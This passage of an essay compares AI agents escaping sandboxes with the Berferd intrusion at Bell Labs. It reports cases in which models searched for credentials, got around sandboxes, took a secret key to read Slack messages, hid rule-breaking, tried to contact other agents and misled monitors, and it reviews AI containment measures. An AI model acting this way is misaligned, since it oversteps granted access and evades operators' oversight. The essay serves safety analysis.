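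Other cases in the same system card are more telling because nobody had asked for an escape. Early versions of Mythos Preview searched for credentials, tried to get around sandboxes and in several cases gained access that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Occasionally they did this after the harness had warned them not to work around the obstacle. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish users' tasks by unwanted means rather than pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic saw no equally severe misbehaviour in the released version, though that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

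Later models rarely did such things. Anthropic's internal monitoring found that Claude Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around network restrictions or safety filters, at a rate Anthropic puts below 0.01 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of Astra, a model released that September. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with simulated tools and flagged 34 of Astra's responses as actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, an office chat system.

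OpenAI blames overeagerness and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. This is close to Anthropic's explanation. Both companies were judging their own products and relied partly on the models' written accounts of their reasons, which can mislead. Still, two competitors with different models reached much the same explanation, and the broken and impossible tasks behind the 2026 incidents are also consistent with it.

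An agent may try to escape confinement because it has a task to finish. That motive differs in kind from Berferd's, but less so from an ordinary employee's. The secretaries at Bell Laboratories also wanted to get out of their editor, because they had documents to format. Administrators could treat such people as harmless because few of them knew how to break into anything, but an agent can have the same motive and also the skill of an intruder.

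### Attempts, knowledge and sharing

Berferd was persistent, and Cheswick's chart shows at least one session on 16 of the 17 days from 19 January to 4 February. But Berferd had to type each command himself, and Cheswick aimed to make him spend more time on the problem than Cheswick did. That was sensible against one person. With agents, an attempt at container escape can cost about a dollar, as Marchand and colleagues found, and thousands of agents can run at once. The difference is one of degree, but it is large enough to make defences that only waste an attacker's time much less useful.

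A model also differs from Berferd in how much it knows. Berferd had what Cheswick called a fine list of security holes, and the Jail's builders hoped to hold him partly by leaving out programs he might use. A model has probably read about most published flaws and can often write a missing tool itself. The best models can also find new flaws. OpenAI reports that in expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and operating system, and used some of them to escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the host. Skilled people have been doing that for decades, but Berferd was not one of them, as far as Cheswick's account shows.

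A good sandbox can still hold a capable model. According to Anthropic, outside testers put an early version of Mythos Preview in a properly configured sandbox with current patches, and it found no new way out. SandboxEscapeBench had no task of this type. The outside test covered only one model with a limited budget, five months before Astra's release, so it doesn't show how well such a sandbox would hold today.

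Human intruders cooperated before AI agents did. Berferd had friends in the Netherlands who exchanged mail about their activities, and he kept a collection of machines he had already broken into. OpenAI's agents pooled their discoveries in July 2026 much faster and in far greater numbers, but compared with human groups this is again a difference of degree. It is a difference in kind for an operator who starts many programs separately, because the operator can no longer assume that each will work alone, as was safe with simple programs like word counters.

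Training appears to affect this habit. On tasks much like those in the July incident, OpenAI found that 43 percent of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs it sampled contained speculation about other agents and how to contact them. The figure for Astra was under 4 percent, and Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2 percent. In another test, OpenAI gave the models a simulated message board full of improper instructions. Sol followed them in 52 percent of runs and Astra in none, although Astra interacted with the board in 27 percent.

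### Consequences, and beliefs about what is real

Dutch law did not forbid hacking at the time, so Berferd faced little legal risk. Cheswick writes that Berferd's friends slowed down when Wietse Venema of Eindhoven University phoned one of their mothers. About a year later the group damaged some Dutch computers, and the authorities then found laws that applied.

Deterrence depends on an intruder who expects to be around for the punishment, but an agent's run usually ends with its task. This is a difference in kind between agents and human intruders. The nearest substitute for deterrence is training, which has to happen before the agent runs but affects every copy of the model. Fear of punishment doesn't always make an intruder safer, either. Berferd tried to wipe the machine, probably to avoid being caught, whereas Anthropic found no effort to hide evidence in the four incidents in which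 its models broke into real systems. However, early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally concealed rule-breaking, so an agent with nothing to fear may still hide things.

Both people and agents can be wrong about where they are. Berferd mistook a man at a keyboard for a slow computer, and his group believed the faked disk crash was real. But they also had information from outside the machine. When the *New York Times* reported on the intruders in April 1991, one of Berferd's friends thought it odd that the Bell Laboratories machine was missing from the article's list of damaged computers.

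Berferd wasted time because of his mistake, but he would have attacked a real machine just as willingly, whereas the Claude models' mistake helped determine whether they attacked at all. A human security tester with the wrong address might make a similar error, but could call the client to check. An agent has to judge its surroundings almost entirely from what it can observe in them, and it often does work in simulations. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra, which was in fact being evaluated, mentioned this in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. The Unix record has no intruder for whom "this is only a test" is so often the correct answer, so this too is a difference of kind.

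### What the defender gains

Cheswick could watch Berferd and warn his victims, but he could not stop him. When Cheswick closed the Jail, Berferd carried on from somewhere else. An agent's operator has much more control. The harness carries out every command, so it can pause the agent between any two commands, and the operator can end the run. A developer can also change how the next version behaves. None of this works on an intruder's exploit program, which follows the same instructions no matter what anyone tells it.

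Training seems to have helped a good deal. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in its products, while Astra never did. However, Astra may behave differently in real work, because its reasoning during the test often included speculation about whether the task was intentionally impossible.

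Stating the limits helps too. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled it out, Astra did so in 2 of 500. That is a thirtyfold reduction, but a system-call filter that let through one forbidden call in 250 would count as broken. AISI doesn't yet know how much Astra's frequent suspicion that the exercise was simulated affected these results.

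Astra often tried to ask the user for permission in these exercises, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In ordinary use a person has to answer such requests, and people who get too many stop reading them, as Claude Code's users did. OpenAI also used simulated office work to test written rules on when a model must stop and get approval. The rules cut the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent for Astra. Giving a model a way to abandon the task may work better than giving it a way to ask, at least when the task is impossible. The Claude model that had a way to abandon the task used it in every replay.

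Operators can also often read an agent's reasoning to learn what it is about to do, whereas an exploit program comes with no such explanation. This advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning gave monitors less information than its predecessor's. A new monitor at Anthropic would have missed Mythos 5's attack because it accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this behaviour in later tests.

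These advantages belong to whoever runs the agent. Hugging Face could not train OpenAI's agents, give them instructions or end their runs. To its staff, the agents were intruders, and apart from having better monitoring, the company was in much the same position as Cheswick.

### A forecast from 2017

Before anyone had an AI agent to confine, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) described what confining a reasoning program would require. The paper is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as able as people at most mental tasks. It divides the job into seven problems: understanding the threat, balancing security against usability, choosing mechanisms, controlling sensitive information, human factors, tripwires that detect trouble, and limiting the damage when one part fails.

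Babcock and colleagues were right about usability. They expected competition to rule out the strictest measures, such as letting the AI answer only a few yes-or-no questions, because these would make it nearly useless. They thought developers would accept convenient measures, including virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, which is a fair description of what OpenAI and Anthropic used. They also feared that researchers would break something critical to security to get around an inconvenient limit. OpenAI's package service was a milder case, since its designers made that exception on purpose.

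Their advice on damage control has also held up. Every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had contained a critical vulnerability within the previous two years, so they recommended combining different kinds of barrier with alarms. OpenAI's repairs after July 2026 use the same combination. They also warned that developers might ignore an alarm they thought was false. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff instead correctly traced an alert to the agents and still let the run continue.

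They were too pessimistic about one kind of tripwire. They thought it was too early to design alarms that responded to the content of an AI's thoughts, because nobody yet knew how such an AI would work. Language models turned out to do much of their reasoning in ordinary words, and developers now routinely monitor that reasoning, although the monitoring has the weaknesses already described.

Their description of the threat was about half right. They started from the theory that an AI with almost any goal would try to preserve itself, improve itself and acquire resources. The agents of 2024 to 2026 did acquire access and credentials, but Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 kept trying to end its own run, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation.

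Babcock and colleagues also expected that only a few people would deal with the AI directly, so a developer could screen them and train them to resist its persuasion. Instead, ordinary users approve agents' commands on their own laptops. So far, people have failed mostly because of fatigue and misunderstandings. Mythos 5 did use persuasion in AISI's test, but on a software maintainer who had never agreed to deal with an AI.

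The forecast was least accurate about what information the AI would have. Babcock and colleagues suggested keeping books on computer security and manuals for the surrounding software away from the AI, and they assumed that researchers would control everything it learned from. Developers instead trained language models on enormous quantities of public text, and some harnesses include a description of the sandbox in the model's prompt. Another suggestion was to keep the AI in a virtual environment with as few clues as possible about the outside world, so that it could not work out that it was software running in the real world. Hiding the outside world from an agent may make an escape harder to plan, but if the boundary has a hole that nobody has noticed, as in the Claude tests, hiding it also makes the agent less likely to recognise that it has left.
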